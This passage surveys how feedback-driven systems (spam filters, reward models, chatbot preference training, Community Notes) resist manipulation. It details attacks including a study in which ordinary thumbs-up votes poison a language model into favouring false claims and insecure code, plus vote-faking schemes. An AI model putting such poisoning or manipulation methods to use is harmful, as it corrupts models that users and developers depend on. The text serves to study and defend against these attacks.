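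The system groups near-identical messages and adds up the trust scores of the trusted users who have reported each group. If the total passes a threshold, the system treats the whole group as spam. Trust runs from 0 to 1 and changes in two ways:

after a reward: new trust = trust + α × (1 − trust)

after a penalty: new trust = trust − β × trust

Users earn a reward, at most once a day, for being among the first to report a message that the system later classifies as spam. They receive a penalty every time they say "not spam" about a message that the system has classified as spam. In the main experiment, α was 0.3 and β was 0.5. A new user would rise from 0 to 0.3 after one reward and 0.51 after two, and a single penalty would then lower her to about 0.26.

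Zheleva and colleagues ran the system on old reports about spam that had already got past the provider's filter. The 34,803 trusted users, less than 1% of all accounts, together reported 43.8% of the known spam groups each day. They sent 92% of their reports within a day of receiving the message, compared with 83.5% for everyone else.

The 43.8% overstates what the system could safely block, because it counts a group as caught after a single trusted report. Requiring more than one, which the researchers consider more realistic, reduced the figure considerably. The rules for gaining and losing trust added little, since the users whom the researchers initially chose for their good records already covered 40.8%. No one could measure how much good mail the system would have blocked, because only about 1% of the daily reports concerned messages that the provider had confirmed as spam.

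Few of the real users became less trusted, and the researchers suggest this was because nobody was trying to cheat a system that was not in use. They therefore simulated 1,000 users, of whom 15% were malicious. The malicious users sent half of each day's reports, and 70% of their reports falsely claimed that spam was good mail. They told the truth the rest of the time to build trust. Honest users made the same false claim by mistake in 20% of their reports.

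| Reward α | Penalty β | Malicious share of trusted users | Honest users who were trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 14% | 100% |

Small rewards and heavy penalties kept the attackers out but also excluded about a fifth of honest users. They worked less well when the attackers told the truth more often, which a spammer can do because he loses nothing by reporting other people's spam.

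The strict settings are especially hard on people who like gray mail. With α at 0.1, β at 0.9 and a trust threshold of 0.9, as in the simulation, if a reader rescues one newsletter that the community considers spam, her trust falls from 0.9 to 0.09. She then needs 21 rewards, at most one a day, to become trusted again. A reader who rescues a newsletter every week never regains trusted status. Zheleva and colleagues accept that users who disagree with the community lose trust, and suggest that subscribers put their mailing lists on an allow list. That protects their own mail, but their opinions still don't influence the shared filter.

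An attacker could also use trusted accounts to block someone else's mail. In one run on real data, the trusted group grew to 2,558 users. The main experiment set the spam threshold at 0.2% of the number of trusted users, which would be about 5.1 for this group. Eighteen accounts with trust just above the minimum of 0.3 could get a competitor's newsletter blocked if they had all subscribed to it. A higher threshold would make this harder but delay the response to real spam.

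At least one company, Cloudmark, uses reporter reputation commercially. Its spam filter weights reporters by their past agreement and disagreement with other recipients, and the company claims that the service filters spam for some 180 million people.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a rater

Yahoo's hashing filter can learn from a user whose labels are consistently reversed. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, built a similar ability into a reward model for simulated robots, which learn from comparisons between pairs of movements. They added one number per rater, α_k, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

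P(rater k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_k × (r(A) − r(B))))

Training adjusts the scores r and the numbers α_k together. A rater who usually agrees with the current scores gets a positive α_k, which gives their choices more influence. The α_k of a rater who answers at random tends towards zero. A rater who consistently prefers the worse movement gets a negative α_k, so the model learns from the opposite of each choice.

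Reversing the sign of every score and every α_k leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This is the same ambiguity as between accuracies of 90% and 10%, and it matters because a robot trained on reversed scores will learn to do the task as badly as possible. Hosseini and colleagues resolve it by starting with all scores at zero and the same positive trust in every rater, so the first training steps follow whichever side has more raters.

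A simulation tested this with four raters whose true types were known. The table shows how often training found the right scores instead of the reversed ones.

| Raters | Scores start at zero | Scores start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

Across every possible mixture of ten raters, the method found the right scores in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, and failed when reversed raters outnumbered reliable ones.

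Simulated robots then learned from three reliable raters and one reversed rater. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the paper's new method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot that learned from the true scores. Standard training with equal weights stayed near zero, and a method that filters out suspicious comparisons reached about half the new method's rate. The paper acknowledges that this comparison favours the new method, because the other methods were not designed for raters who are consistently wrong. The gap was smaller when the fourth rater answered at random instead.

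A more suitable baseline was a version of Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates the probability that each rater reports the right preference. On a walking task with two reliable raters, two random ones and one who reported reversed preferences, this baseline levelled off at a score of about 850 and later fell to roughly 700, while the new method stayed at about 950.

All these raters were programs, and each was reliable, random or reversed relative to one true set of scores, so none had a legitimate preference of its own. If a chatbot company used the method on users who disagree, a person who consistently wanted the opposite of what most people want would get a negative α_k, and the company would train its chatbot on the reverse of her feedback.

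The method also depends on liars being consistent. When the simulated adversary reversed only some of its answers, its α_k ended up near zero or slightly positive. A spammer who votes honestly on everything except his own campaign would look very reliable. An attacker could exploit the inversion by lying until the system reverses his answers and then telling the truth about the one item he wants it to get wrong.

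### Fake "not spam" votes on web mail

Real spammers have attacked user voting on a large scale. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large web-mail provider. Spammers had hijacked users' accounts and were using bots to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Each false vote counted as evidence in the shared filter that the message was legitimate, so spammers could keep using the same sending addresses for longer.

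Stolen accounts are a serious problem for a reputation system because they may already have years of honest reports, while a new account needs time to earn trust. The owner may also keep reporting spam correctly while the spammer votes from the same account.

Ramachandran and colleagues looked for groups of accounts that behaved alike instead of judging each account separately. It is normal for one person to rescue a message from the spam folder, but thousands of unrelated people are unlikely to rescue mail from the same long list of senders. Their clustering method identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers had probably taken over, with an estimated false positive rate of 0.17%. They found it nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which were designed to find accounts that send spam.

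If 0.17% is the share of honest accounts that the method wrongly flags, a service with 100 million honest voters would distrust 170,000 of them. These errors may not be random. Subscribers to several newsletters from one small publisher would mark mail from the same senders as not spam, so a clustering method could mistake them for a small group of fake accounts. An operator can reduce the harm by ignoring a flagged account's votes in the shared filter while still applying them to that user's own inbox.

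In 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and several companies he controlled over unwanted mail and manipulation of Hotmail's spam filter, according to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010). Microsoft alleged that they used accounts created to move the companies' messages out of the junk folder. It had also sued Mizhen in 2003 over spam to Hotmail users, and he had settled by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop.

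An associate of Mizhen's replied that the messages were not spam, since many users had moved them to their inboxes. Counting those moves could not settle the question, because the answer depends on who controlled the accounts. Finding that out takes the kind of investigation a court can carry out, which a spam filter has no means of conducting.

### Poisoning a chatbot with ordinary votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether an ordinary user could do something similar to a chatbot whose developer trains it on users' votes. Their attacker can only choose what to ask and give each answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, so he has to get the model to give the answer he wants some of the time and then reward it.

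The researchers trained a small open model with 7 billion parameters on a mix of the attacker's votes and ordinary feedback from a public dataset. In the main tests, they poisoned 200 of the 2,000 training examples. One attack promoted false claims about an invented animal. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice tests before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that score would not have noticed the attack.

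Each of these tests offered two options, however, so random guessing would pick the false claim half the time. The weaker version of the attack made the model choose the true and false claims about equally often, and the stronger version made it choose the false claim moderately more often.

The model also rarely repeated invented facts when it answered in its own words. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the attack did not change its open-ended answers. With 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in 16% of answers, but an attacker is unlikely to supply half of a large developer's feedback.

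Insecure programming was easier to teach. After the attack with 200 poisoned examples, 60% of the model's programs did not check whether a website's security certificate was genuine. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to make it contradict what it has learned. If that is right, attackers have more to gain from promoting existing bad practices than from inventing facts.

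In a test with false financial news, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on their share of the data. The model chose the false headline in 34% of tests before the attack, and in 73% after training on about 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones. According to the researchers, the number matters more because the poisoned votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and don't counteract them. A spammer has a harder time because other recipients will report his campaign. If nobody else asks about the attacker's subject, no votes oppose his, and a larger service is no better protected than a small one.

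The training method seems to matter more than Hillel and colleagues suggest. Most of their results come from a method that learns from single votes. When they switched to direct preference optimisation, the figures were only 11% for multiple-choice tests and 5% for open answers. These effects are much smaller than the main results, though the researchers call them comparable. They also could not test whatever safeguards commercial developers use.

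### Defences for language models

Several newer methods make preference training less sensitive to bad feedback, including two described by Hosseini and colleagues. Robust DPO (2024) assumes that some labels are flipped at random and corrects the training formula for it. RE-PO (2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct, much as Dawid and Skene did, and reduces the influence of doubtful labels.

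Neither assumption fits the attack by Hillel and colleagues well. An attacker's votes all favour the same claim, so a correction for random flips will not cancel them. Estimating reliability works when others have judged the same or similar answers, but an attacker who picks an obscure subject may be the only one voting on it. The attacker can also vote honestly on ordinary questions to make the account look reliable. RE-PO might still catch the attacker if these votes contradict what the model has learned from others, but only a test against this kind of attack would show how often.

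Developers can also see who voted, when, and on what kind of conversation, which these formulas leave out. They could ignore votes on answers whose wording the user had largely dictated, since such votes are weak evidence of the answer's quality. They could also look for accounts that vote repeatedly on one narrow subject, as Ramachandran and colleagues looked for accounts that voted alike, or limit how much any one account can influence the model.

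A sincere specialist may also vote repeatedly on one narrow subject, and she may be the only user who knows that the chatbot's usual answer is wrong. If the question is factual, the developer can check her claim against independent sources before training on it. Votes on matters of taste can't be checked this way, and an unusual one is no reason to distrust the person who cast it.

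## Limiting the influence of any one participant

An operator who cannot tell a sincere specialist from an attacker can still limit how far either moves the result. Suppose nine honest raters give a post the scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 9, and two attackers each give it 100. The attackers raise the mean from 5 to about 22.3, but they raise the median (the middle score when sorted) only from 5 to 6.

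Taking the median is a form of robust aggregation, which means combining inputs so that a minority of them, whatever their values, cannot move the result far. The trimmed mean, another form, drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. In this example, dropping two scores from each end also gives 6.

Neither rule has to identify the attackers. If they had given the post 9 instead of 100, both rules would still have produced 6, so a plausible false rating has the same effect here as an extreme one. The protection ends once attackers are in the majority, and ten of them would make the median 100.

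### Why honest disagreement helps attackers

Now suppose the honest raters nearly agree, and their scores run from 4.6 to 5.4 in steps of 0.1. The same two attackers move the median only from 5.0 to 5.1. The honest scores are ten times closer together, so the attack moves the median a tenth as far.

A better rule would not remove this problem, because an attacker can give the same scores as a rater with unusual tastes. Suppose the operator sees the scores 1 to 9 and two extra 9s, and knows that two of the eleven raters are lying. If the liars gave the extra 9s, the honest average is 5. If they gave the 1 and the 2, it is about 6.7. The scores are the same in both cases, so any estimate will be off by at least 0.8 in one of them. With the closely packed scores and two extra 5.4s, the unavoidable error is only 0.08.

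Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, use a definition of robustness that makes this dependence explicit. Out of n participants, up to f may send anything at all, where f is less than half of n. A rule F is robust if

‖F(v₁, …, v_n) − v̄‖² ≤ κ × average of ‖v_i − v̄‖² over the honest participants

Here v₁ to v_n are the inputs, v̄ is the average of the honest ones, and κ measures how much protection the rule gives, with a smaller κ meaning more protection. The inequality must hold whichever participants are honest. In both examples above, the median's squared error is 15% of the average squared distance between the honest scores and their mean. The best rules achieve a κ roughly proportional to f/n, the attackers' share of the participants.

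When participants train a model together, the inputs are corrections to the model's weights instead of scores. Each training step then includes a small error that the attackers cause. Under standard assumptions about the loss, the model's remaining error after T steps is at most

a constant × κG² + a term that shrinks with every step

where G² limits how much the honest participants' corrections differ from one another. Researchers call such differences heterogeneity. Longer training removes the shrinking term but not the other one, which forms an error floor. According to Allouah and colleagues, earlier work proved that no method can lower this floor by more than a constant factor under the same conditions.

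For a mail service, robust aggregation therefore works best on messages that honest users already agree about. A few fake accounts can hardly change how the service classifies an obvious fraud, but they may change how it classifies a newsletter, because honest users disagree about it.

### Honest preferences and dishonest reports

A genuine rater may also lie to get a result she prefers, as the 55 raters did when they falsely ranked answer B below answer C. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other raters report.

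The median has this property in simple cases. Suppose each of the nine honest raters wants the published score to be as close as possible to her own. If the operator publishes the mean, the rater who wants 9 can get it by reporting 45. If the operator publishes the median, reporting 45 changes nothing, and reporting anything below 5 moves the result further from what she wants.

Chatbot training usually works more like the mean. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with two raters and two answers. One rater cares only about detail and the other only about a second quality, such as friendliness. Answer A has 0.5 units of each, while answer B has 0.75 units of detail and no friendliness. A is worth a total of 1 to the two raters and B 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks A.

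The rater who wants detail can do better by claiming to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail. This lowers her reported value for A to zero and the reported total for A to 0.5, so B wins. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the other rater gets nothing.

Training for the worst-off group does not help. Suppose the other rater values both qualities at half weight, so that A is worth 0.5 to each rater, while B is worth 0.75 to the rater who wants detail and 0.375 to the other. With honest ratings, MaxMin-RLHF would pick A. The same lie makes A look worthless to the rater who wants detail, so the method picks B to raise the lowest score.

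A single liar can do far more damage than this. In a version of the paper's example with invented numbers, nine raters each put a weight of 1 on accuracy, and no rater may claim a weight above 9. Answer A has 10 units of accuracy, worth 90 to them in total. Answer B has 0.1 units of humour, which only a tenth rater wants, and 10.1 units of formality, which nobody wants. If the tenth rater claims a weight of 9 on formality, B's reported value is 90.9 and B wins, so the tenth rater gains 0.1 while the others lose 90 in total.

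He succeeds only because the nine care mildly about accuracy. If each had given it a weight of 2, he could not have outweighed them. Still, the example shows why capping how strongly each rater can claim to feel is not enough. The cap has to be high enough for people who really do feel strongly, so others can falsely claim to feel just as strongly.

### What a strategyproof method must give up

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, and that more data does not raise this limit. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, a voting rule that is strategyproof for every possible set of preferences must either always follow the same voter or only choose between the same two options.

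Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. All ten also like the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each of them and 9.9 in total. A rule that follows one rater selects her favourite, worth about 1 in total. Picking the rater by lottery gives no one a reason to misreport their preferences, but the total is still about 1.

Kleine Buening and colleagues present this as a trade-off between honest reporting and the raters' overall benefit. This is a worst-case result, so it gives little information about raters whose favourites overlap. It also applies only to methods that must work for any preferences, so an operator can still look for a better method when preferences are more orderly.

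### A median of preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works under one such restriction. It describes each answer by a known list of features, such as length or formality, and each rater by a weight on every feature. It assumes the chatbot can raise or lower each feature independently.

The operator fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each rater's comparisons to estimate the rater's weights and a range of uncertainty around them. For each feature, it then takes the median weight across raters. It considers every median that the uncertainty ranges allow and picks the chatbot behaviour whose worst-case performance across them is best.

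Suppose three of five raters slightly prefer shorter answers, each with a weight of −1 on length, and two strongly prefer longer ones, each with a weight of +4. The median is −1, so the chatbot gives short answers. The two could each claim a weight of +100 without changing the median. If one of the other three pretended to prefer long answers, the median would become positive and she would get long answers, which she doesn't want. When features are independent, only the sign of each median matters, so raters are in effect voting on whether answers should have more or less of each feature.

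With perfect knowledge of the reported weights, the method is exactly strategyproof. In practice it has to estimate them, and an error can flip the sign of a median that is close to zero. The proof therefore only limits what a rater can gain by lying:

gain ≤ constant × c × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The factor c is large if the rater's comparisons cover some kinds of chatbot behaviour poorly. Collecting four times as many comparisons from each rater halves the limit.

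The drawback is that the method needs a lot of data. If all raters are honest, the upper bound on the lost average benefit has one term that shrinks as the number of raters k grows, roughly √(d/k), and another that grows with k, roughly k√(d/n). Keeping the second term constant with ten times as many raters would require a hundred times as many comparisons from each. The method may need less in practice because this is only an upper bound, but the preprint has no experiments to show how much less.

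The independence assumption is also hard to satisfy. For example, a chatbot can't keep adding detail while making its answers shorter. If two features depend on each other, raters may again be able to gain on one by misreporting their preference on the other, as in the example with detail and friendliness.

Another problem is the preprint's claim that the method approaches the best average benefit as raters and comparisons increase. The proof treats the median weight of many raters as close to their average weight, which works if preferences are spread evenly around the middle. But if 60% of a population have a weight of −1 on length and 40% have +4, the median is −1 and the average is +1, however many raters the operator recruits. The method then gives everyone short answers, although long ones would do more good in total.

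### Sharing only part of a model

An operator that trains personal models can also contain attackers by limiting how much each model learns from other people's data. Yahoo's hashing filter was an early filter that combined shared and personal parts, but its designers did not work out how much sharing is safe. Allouah and colleagues did so for federated learning, in which participants keep their data on their own devices and exchange only corrections to a model.

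In their scheme, participant i looks for the model θ that minimises

(1 − λ) × L_i(θ) + λ × L_C(θ)

where L_i is the model's loss on the participant's own data and L_C is the average loss of all the honest participants. With λ at 0 the participant works alone, and with λ at 1 the participants share fully. Nobody knows who is honest, so the algorithm estimates the direction that reduces L_C by applying a robust rule to everyone's corrections.

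The simplest case is estimating an average. Each participant has m noisy measurements of a personal quantity, such as a user's typical rating of newsletters, and combines two figures:

estimate = (1 − λ) × own average + λ × robust average of everyone's averages

The participant's own average is noisy if m is small. The robust average is less noisy, but it reflects other people's tastes and whatever the attackers have managed to add. When there are many honest participants, the value of λ with the best guarantee is about

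λ* = s / ((1 + κ) × s + D_i + κΔ²)

Here s is the variance of a single measurement divided by m, D_i is the squared distance between participant i's true value and the honest average, and Δ² is the average of that squared distance over all honest participants. λ* increases with noise in the participant's own data and decreases with how unusual their tastes are, how much the others disagree, and the share of attackers.

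Allouah and colleagues simulated 600 participants, 100 of them attackers, with 20 measurements each. The standard deviation was 15 for the measurements and 2 for the participants' true values. The table applies the formula to these settings and some variations, for a participant at a typical distance from the average. The error columns show the guaranteed limits on squared error, scaled so that the limit for working alone is 1.

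| Setting | Best λ | Error at best λ | Error with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attackers | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| No attackers | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| 150 attackers | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| Honest participants identical | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| True values spread twice as widely | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.03 |
| Ten times as many measurements each | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.69 |

Full sharing has a worse guarantee than working alone whenever the best λ is below one half. The most common cause is having plenty of one's own data. A mail user who labels hundreds of messages, for example, has little to gain from other people's opinions, and sharing exposes that user to disagreement and attackers.

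The simulated errors followed the formula's trends closely. With 150 attackers, choosing the right λ halved the error compared with working alone, almost exactly as the table predicts. When the honest participants were nearly identical, the best λ in the simulation was close to 1, somewhat higher than the formula's 0.80. The simulated attackers used a fairly simple attack, which was to send their values with the sign reversed. Less sharing might have been best against a stronger attack.

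For a classifier such as a spam filter, Allouah and colleagues derive an approximate rule:

λ* ≈ (√(P/m) − Φ_i) / ((f/n) × G²), kept between 0 and 1

P measures how flexible the model is, m is the number of examples each participant has, and Φ_i measures how far participant i's data differ from the honest average. The square root estimates how much a participant suffers from having too little data for such a flexible model. If Φ_i is larger than this estimate, the participant should work alone even when there are no attackers. Otherwise, the best λ depends on the attackers' share multiplied by how much the honest corrections vary (G²). For example, if the numerator is 0.06 and G² is 0.6, λ* is 1 with 10% attackers, 0.5 with 20% and 0.33 with 30%. The rule leaves out constants and logarithms, so an operator can use it to judge whether λ should rise or fall, but not to set its value.

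The researchers tested partial sharing with 20 participants on a phishing-detection dataset and on the MNIST handwritten digits. Their robust rule was a trimmed mean with an extra step for participants whose data differ. With nine attackers, full sharing failed, scoring below 50% on the participants' own test data. With three or six attackers and little data per participant, an intermediate λ did better on the digits than no sharing or full sharing. The same happened on the phishing data with three attackers.

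In these tests, participants differed in how many examples of each class they had. They agreed on the right label for each example, such as a handwritten 7. The theory also covers people who label the same newsletter differently, but the experiments provide no direct evidence about them.

The algorithm also scales poorly, because each participant runs a separate training procedure and needs a correction from every other participant at every step. That is 380 corrections per step for 20 participants and about a trillion for a million. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge the inefficiency and present the algorithm mainly as a way to study how much sharing is worthwhile.

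### Ditto's cheaper version

Ditto, a method that Tian Li and colleagues published in 2021, trains one shared model w and lets each participant adjust a personal copy v:

minimise L_i(v) + (γ/2) × ‖v − w‖²

As γ increases, the personal model follows the participant's own data less and stays closer to the shared model. When the task is to estimate an average with squared loss, the result is the same kind of mixture as before, with λ equal to γ / (1 + γ). If a participant's own average is 5, attackers have pushed the shared average to 9, and γ is 0.25, then λ is 0.2 and her estimate is 5.8.

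Ditto is much more practical for a large service because participants train only one shared model, w, between them. But a personal copy protects its owner only to the extent that her own data pulls it away from w. Someone who has never labelled a message gets w with whatever damage the attackers have done to it, so the operator still needs a robust rule for training w.

Ditto's theoretical results are narrower than those for the interpolation. Allouah and colleagues point out that Ditto's results cover only linear regression and attackers who send random noise. They don't cover an attacker who wants a particular campaign delivered, because that attacker would not send random noise.

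### Items that hardly anyone has rated

The guarantees so far assume that attackers are a minority of the people whose inputs the rule combines. A site with millions of videos cannot count on that for every video, because many will have no honest ratings. If one attacker rates such a video 100, the mean and the median are both 100.

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) presents a rule that limits each voter's influence instead of assuming that most voters are honest. Removing any single voter can change an item's score by at most L, so F attackers can move a score by at most F × L.

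One component of the rule is a modified median. It chooses the score z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θ_n|

where θ_n are the scores that voters gave and 0 is the neutral score. Each voter pulls z towards her own score with the same force, however far away it is. The z² term pulls z back towards 0, and more strongly the further z has moved. With L at 0.5, one voter who gives 100 raises the result to 0.5, and ten such voters raise it to 5. Only with 200 of them does it reach 100.

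In the example with nine honest raters and two attackers, this rule gives 5.5 with a neutral score of 5, while the ordinary median gives 6. But the rule treats honest enthusiasts the same way as attackers. If three people each rate an obscure video 4 points above neutral, its score rises by only 1.5 points, and it takes eight such people to raise it by the full 4.

A per-account limit also doesn't constrain someone who opens many accounts. The operator has to check that voters are separate people, or at least make extra accounts hard to open.

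Voters use the rating scale differently, which causes a further problem when each of them rates only a few items. A harsh critic's 6 may be higher praise than a generous one's 9. A common remedy is to stretch each voter's scores to cover the whole scale, but this gives a mediocre video the top mark if it is the best one a voter has seen. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method that adjusts each voter's scale in isolation can always recover preferences that all the voters share.

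The full procedure, Mehestan, therefore compares voters with one another to put their scores on a common scale before combining them. Suppose the true values of four videos are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the voters rate the first three videos −3, −2 and 0, and the other half rate the last three 0, 4 and 6. The first group rated the two middle videos 2 points apart, and the second rated them 4 points apart. The second group's scale is therefore twice as wide, and after correcting for this the two groups agree completely.

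Mehestan recovers voters' preferences while keeping every voter within the limit L, provided that all voters share the same preferences, every pair of voters has scored at least two of the same items differently, and enough voters have scored each item. The researchers conjecture that no rule with such a limit could guarantee recovering preferences that only a majority shares. Their experiments included malicious voters who sent random scores. Coordinated votes for one video would be a harder test, although the limit on each voter would still apply.

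### Guarantees for corrupted preference data

Chatbot developers face both problems at once, because a model learns from votes on many subjects, some of which attract few votes. Robust methods for preference training usually assume that an attacker controls a limited share of the comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues list the study by Mandal and colleagues and two others from 2024. In those two, the attacker can only reverse preferences.

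A limit on the share of corrupted comparisons can be misleading, since one of the attacks by Hillel and colleagues needed only about 1% of the data. Even if the chatbot were guaranteed to lose little of its average quality, an attacker could control every vote on his chosen subject. That subject would then resemble the video with one rating, and a cap on each account's influence over each subject would address the problem more directly.

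*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) proposes Hölder-DPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation that reduces the influence of comparisons that conflict strongly with the rest. The method also estimates which labels are wrong, without needing a set of verified ones. The researchers report that it accurately detected mislabelled comparisons in controlled datasets. It also found substantial noise in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and removing the suspected errors improved several training methods.

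The controlled tests are stronger evidence that the method finds mistakes, because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. There is no such record for HH-RLHF, the dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements that Siththaranjan and colleagues used to study conflicting instructions. A label that looks wrong when judged for helpfulness may be correct when judged for harmlessness, so deleting it could improve the measured results by removing a minority's view. Developers could test for this by asking the original raters about the suspected errors again.

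Such a test would also help with a more general gap, since most guarantees treat heterogeneity and robustness separately. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues still list both among the subjects that need more research.

### Whether caps silence people who care more

The median and the capped vote protect a system by ignoring how strongly people feel, but some people have good reason to feel strongly. In the example of the five raters, two people gain 4 points each from longer answers and three lose 1 point each, so longer answers would do more good than harm. The median still rejects them, because the two people are outnumbered and the size of their gain doesn't count. In the same way, a small group that depends on a feature, such as blind users who need images described in words, can be outvoted by a large group that finds it slightly annoying.

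Defenders of caps can answer that the operator only knows how strongly people claim to feel. Once large claims earn more influence, people with mild preferences have a reason to make them too, and attackers will make the largest claims. The rater who pretended to care about formality gained a tenth of a point by making nine other people lose almost everything. Giving more influence to stronger claims would not protect an intense minority either, because anyone could claim to feel even more strongly.

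This is a good argument against unlimited influence but a weaker one for ignoring intensity altogether. Allouah and colleagues also describe a compromise, the Lipschitz-robustified mean, which averages the scores after pulling extreme ones towards a modified median. Scores may lie further from that median as the number of voters grows, but no voter can change the result by more than a set limit, L. If all scores lie within 4 points of neutral and L is 0.5, the rule gives the ordinary mean once 64 people have voted.

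If 60 voters rate an item −1 and 40 rate it +4, the median is −1 but the mean is +1, because the mean reflects how strongly the minority feels. The minority can also exaggerate. If the site accepted any number, all 40 could report 11.5 and raise the mean to +4, their true rating. Capping ratings at +4 would prevent this, but it would also hide the difference between voters whose true rating is +4 and those who would rate the item higher.

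Personal models avoid much of the conflict. The two raters who want long answers can have them without the other three losing anything. The operator can then cap influence on the shared part without overriding anyone's own settings. Partial sharing partly does this automatically, because the best λ is lower for people whose preferences are far from the average. But those people need enough data of their own to benefit, and a minority of occasional users may not have it.

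When everyone must receive the same result, the operator needs evidence besides the votes to show what is at stake. For example, it could ask blind users what they can no longer do when a chatbot stops describing images, then check their answers by trying those tasks with a screen reader. This takes more work than counting votes, but a rater who only claims to care would find this evidence much harder to fake.

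## Requiring agreement between people who usually disagree

Everyone who reads a public post sees the same fact-check under it, so the platform can't settle disputes about it by personalising it. If the platform counts votes, the larger camp decides. Taking the median would not help, because the median of yes-or-no votes is the majority's answer. Bridging is a rule that counts an item as good only if it has approval from people who usually disagree with each other.

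The best-known example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. X, then called Twitter, launched it in 2021 as Birdwatch, and Meta, TikTok and Google have since started similar programmes. Contributors write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading. Other contributors rate each note "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0), and X displays the note under the post if it scores high enough.

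### How X scores a note

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula that X uses to predict the rating of note n by contributor u:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall mean, i_u is the contributor's leniency and i_n is the note's quality. The last term multiplies the contributor's viewpoint f_u by the note's viewpoint f_n. Viewpoints can be positive or negative, so the term raises the predicted rating when their signs match and lowers it when they differ. X estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without asking anyone about their politics, although the main disagreement usually turns out to be political. A note needs a quality score above about 0.40 to be displayed.

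Suppose ten contributors of average leniency rate two notes. Eight have a viewpoint of −0.5 and two have +0.5. Each note gets eight "helpful" ratings and two "not helpful" ones, so both notes would get the same result under a majority vote.

| Note | "Helpful" ratings from the eight | "Helpful" ratings from the two | Note's viewpoint | Note's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 0 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
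| Second | 6 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The overall mean and the average leniency are both about 0.17, so the formula predicts a rating of 0.34 from these contributors for a neutral note of zero quality. A "helpful" rating is 0.66 above that prediction, and a "not helpful" rating is 0.34 below it. For the first note, the two camps average 0.66 and −0.34 relative to the prediction. The viewpoint term accounts for the gap between them, so the note's quality is the midpoint, 0.16. For the second note, the camps average 0.41 and 0.66, so its quality is about 0.54. Because the midpoint weights the camps equally, the two contributors at +0.5 have as much influence on the quality score as the other eight combined, before any further adjustment.

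The scores in the table differ slightly from these midpoints because the fitting procedure penalises large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) gives the penalty as 0.15 for quality and 0.03 for viewpoint, so the procedure attributes support to a shared viewpoint rather than to quality where possible.

The table scales these penalties to ten ratings. X's live system scales them to the average note, which has about 69 ratings, so it is harder for a note with few ratings to pass. If ten average contributors spread evenly across viewpoints all called a note helpful, its quality would rise only to about 0.33. It would take sixteen such contributors to raise it above 0.40.

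The data that X had published by January 2025 contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. About 60% of the ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had Helpful status. Another 4.0% had Not Helpful status, and the remaining 88.1% still needed more ratings.

### Faking agreement between opponents

X infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a coordinated group can fake them. Some of the group's accounts first rate notes the way one camp typically would, and others the way the opposing camp would. When they all later rate the same note "helpful", the formula counts their votes as agreement between opponents.

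Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes at xAI, tested this on a copy of the real data. Their simulated accounts acquired viewpoints between about −0.4 and 0.4. The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would push each recent note over the threshold. If attackers could acquire any viewpoint from −1 to 1, fewer than ten ratings would be enough for up to 10.7% of the notes that scored below the median of 0.24. The figure fell to 7.0% when attackers were limited to the range that the simulated accounts reached.

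Notes closer to the threshold were easier to promote. Fewer than ten ratings would have promoted 27% to 32% of all notes below the 0.40 threshold, but none of those below −0.05, the level at which X rates a note Not Helpful. A handful of ratings could also have pulled many displayed notes below the threshold.

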